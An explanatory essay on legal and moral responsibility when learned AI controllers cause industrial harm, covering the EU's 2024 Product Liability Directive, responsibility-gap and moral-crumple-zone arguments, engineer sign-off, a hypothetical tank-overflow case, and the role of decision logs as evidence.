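The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) explicitly defines software as a product, including an AI system supplied over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court must consider how the product's safety is affected by any ability it has to keep learning. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

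The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

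National laws will still differ. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict or exclude this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for learned controllers, whose makers may argue that no known test would have found the fault.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. A worker with burns could claim from the model supplier, but a neighbouring company could not claim for a ruined warehouse, and the operating company could not claim for its own tank. Both companies would have to rely on contracts or on national negligence law.

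The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such negligence claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The warehouse owner must therefore prove its case under national rules written mostly for human decisions.

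### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know enough about its behaviour and control it. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from experience, so its maker and its user can't fully predict it. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

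Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. He points out that a machine using reinforcement learning has to make mistakes to learn. The controller at Yokkaichi made its early mistakes in a simulator, and engineers then checked its behaviour for months. They could not predict every valve movement, but they knew far more about the controller than Matthias assumes.

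The company also chose to use the system. People can be to blame for taking an unreasonable risk even if they don't know exactly what will go wrong, as a drunk driver is to blame without knowing whom the car will hit. Total could not have known on which night the gauge would stick, but the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. The size of the explosion surprised the investigators too. Total at first argued in court that it could not have foreseen damage to buildings more than 451 m away, but it dropped the argument early in the trial.

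This reply does not cover a company that tests its controller thoroughly, keeps independent safeguards, and still has an accident that no reasonable test would have predicted. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, but the same is true when a well-inspected valve breaks. Strict liability or insurance can still compensate the victims. The gap Matthias describes is therefore mainly a gap in blame, and smaller than it first appears.

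Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, because people can decide who will be responsible for a technology as they develop it. A plant could name the manager who approves each retraining, the engineer who tests it and the person who may switch the controller off. Each of them would also need the time, information and authority to do the job, because otherwise naming them only determines in advance whom the company will blame.

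### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a system causes harm, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. After the reactor's normal supply of cooling water failed, a relief valve opened and stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, so the operators thought it was shut. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

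The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called the operators' actions the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It also listed reasons for those actions, including poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. A valve had stuck open in a similar incident at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to these operators. Elish argues that "operator error" is a misleading summary of such an accident, because the operators had only limited control over what happened.

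The Buncefield case partly fits Elish's argument. The only negligence Total and HOSL admitted was the supervisor's, such as failing to notice the stuck gauge. But the judge also found fault at head office, and the criminal court fined companies. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board looked beyond the operators' mistakes at Texas City, which suggests that a thorough investigation can keep blame from falling on the nearest person.

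AI makes the problem worse when a company relies on an operator to catch errors that people are bad at catching. An operator who has four minutes to diagnose a fault that the software has masked may be the last person able to prevent an accident and still bear little blame for it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems with different remedies. It may be hard to find anyone who deserves blame. The people involved may be unable to explain or reflect on what they did. The public may be unable to get an explanation from those in power. Engineers and operators may not know what they are supposed to prevent, or may lack the means to prevent it.

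Clear authority over each decision would help with the first problem, and controllers that engineers can test and explain would help with the second. Giving the regulator access to the records addresses the third. The last problem calls for training and enough time to act, and solving it is arguably the most useful because that can prevent the accident. No single measure deals with all four problems, so a well-insured company, for example, may still be unable to explain why its tank overflowed.

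### The engineer's signature

In the United States, a licensed engineer who signs a design takes professional responsibility for it, and can lose the licence for careless work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) puts public safety first among an engineer's duties and applies this to AI. If a supplier can't say how its system behaves when the network fails, for instance, the engineer should record this as a finding, which is evidence that somebody did the analysis.

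NSPE gives the example of a 2023 accident at an Australian coal mine. Driverless trucks lost contact with their central system, and an excavator operator left his cab during the outage. As he was returning to it, the connection came back and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The engineering question is who decided that a truck could resume work by itself as soon as the network returned. Before it starts operating, a plant that uses a remote controller needs to settle who makes that decision for its own equipment.

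An engineer's signature covers only what the engineer could examine. An engineer who approved one version of a controller is hardly to blame for a retrained version that nobody showed them, but might be to blame if the approved design let the supplier install new versions without review. The same applies to a certifier who assessed only the trip. In many American states, engineers who work on their own employer's plant don't need a licence, so there may be no signature.

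### A retrained controller overfills the tank

Suppose that in 2028 a supplier in the EU retrains the example tank's controller. The tank has an alarm and a trip but no float valve. The new version of the controller handles a stopped outlet pump badly, and one night the pump stops and the controller leaves the inlet open. The operator misses the alarm among dozens of others. A technician has left the trip switched off after a test, so the tank overflows and the vapour catches fire. The fire burns an employee and a passer-by, and damages a neighbouring company's warehouse.

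The operating company has to explain the accident to the regulator, and a court may fine it for the disabled trip regardless of what the controller did. The passer-by can claim from the model supplier under the new directive, or from the operating company if it was negligent. The disabled trip doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the passer-by, but the supplier can try to recover part of the money from the operating company.

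| What the evidence shows | Whose position gets worse | Whose position gets better |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installed the update remotely, and the company could not refuse it. | Model supplier | Operating company |
| The company retrained the controller itself, without the supplier. | Operating company | Model supplier |
| The supplier warned that it had not tested pump failures, and the company went ahead. | Operating company and whoever approved the update | Model supplier, in part |
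| The integrator connected the pump's status signal wrongly. | Integrator | Model supplier |
| The level reading was stuck at 2.9 m. | Sensor maker or maintenance contractor | Model supplier |
| The alarm was one of 80 in ten minutes. | Operating company | Control-room operator |
| The company told the operator to ignore level alarms during updates. | Operating company | Control-room operator |

In the case in the second row, the operating company might legally become the manufacturer. If a company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service, the directive treats that company as the manufacturer of the modified product. Whether retraining is a substantial modification will depend on how much it changes the controller's behaviour and risks.

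The contract mostly decides how the companies share the bill. Suppose the claims come to €10 million and a court holds the operating company 60% responsible and the supplier 40%. Unless the contract changes that split, the operating company pays €6 million and the supplier pays €4 million. If the contract limits what the operating company can recover from the supplier to €500,000, and the victims claim everything from the operating company, that company ends up paying €9.5 million. The victims receive the same amount either way. If the supplier has gone out of business, as Motherwell had, the operating company may have to pay the whole €10 million.

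### What the decision trace can prove

Most rows in the table depend on records. Vyas and colleagues call a decision trace "non-negotiable for industrial use" of language-model agents. They would store each proposed action with the information the model retrieved, the validator's verdict, the outcome and the exact model version. A learned valve controller needs a similar record of its readings, commands and software version.

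If the system uses a fixed policy, engineers can replay the accident by feeding the recorded readings to the old and new versions in a simulator. If the old version closes the inlet when the pump stops and the new one leaves it open, the update was very probably a cause. If both leave it open, the flaw is older, and investigators need to find out why earlier tests missed it. A language-model agent is harder to replay because its answers vary and the supplier may have retired the model. The reasons it gave at the time are also weak evidence of why it acted.

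The trace must include what people saw and did. At Buncefield, data entered into the gauge system at 7:02 p.m. correctly identified the pipeline filling Tank 912, but the supervisor later acted as if the other pipeline were filling it. He did not testify, and the judge found it difficult to establish what he had believed that night. For the invented tank, the record should show which alarms appeared on the operator's screen, who approved the update and who last switched off the trip.

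Whoever holds the system's records may have a reason to destroy them. An operating company could store a copy with an independent party, and its contract with the supplier could require the supplier to preserve every version of the controller. The company should also keep its records for as long as an injured person can bring a claim. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. A company that deletes its logs after six months may destroy evidence that would have cleared its own control-room operator.
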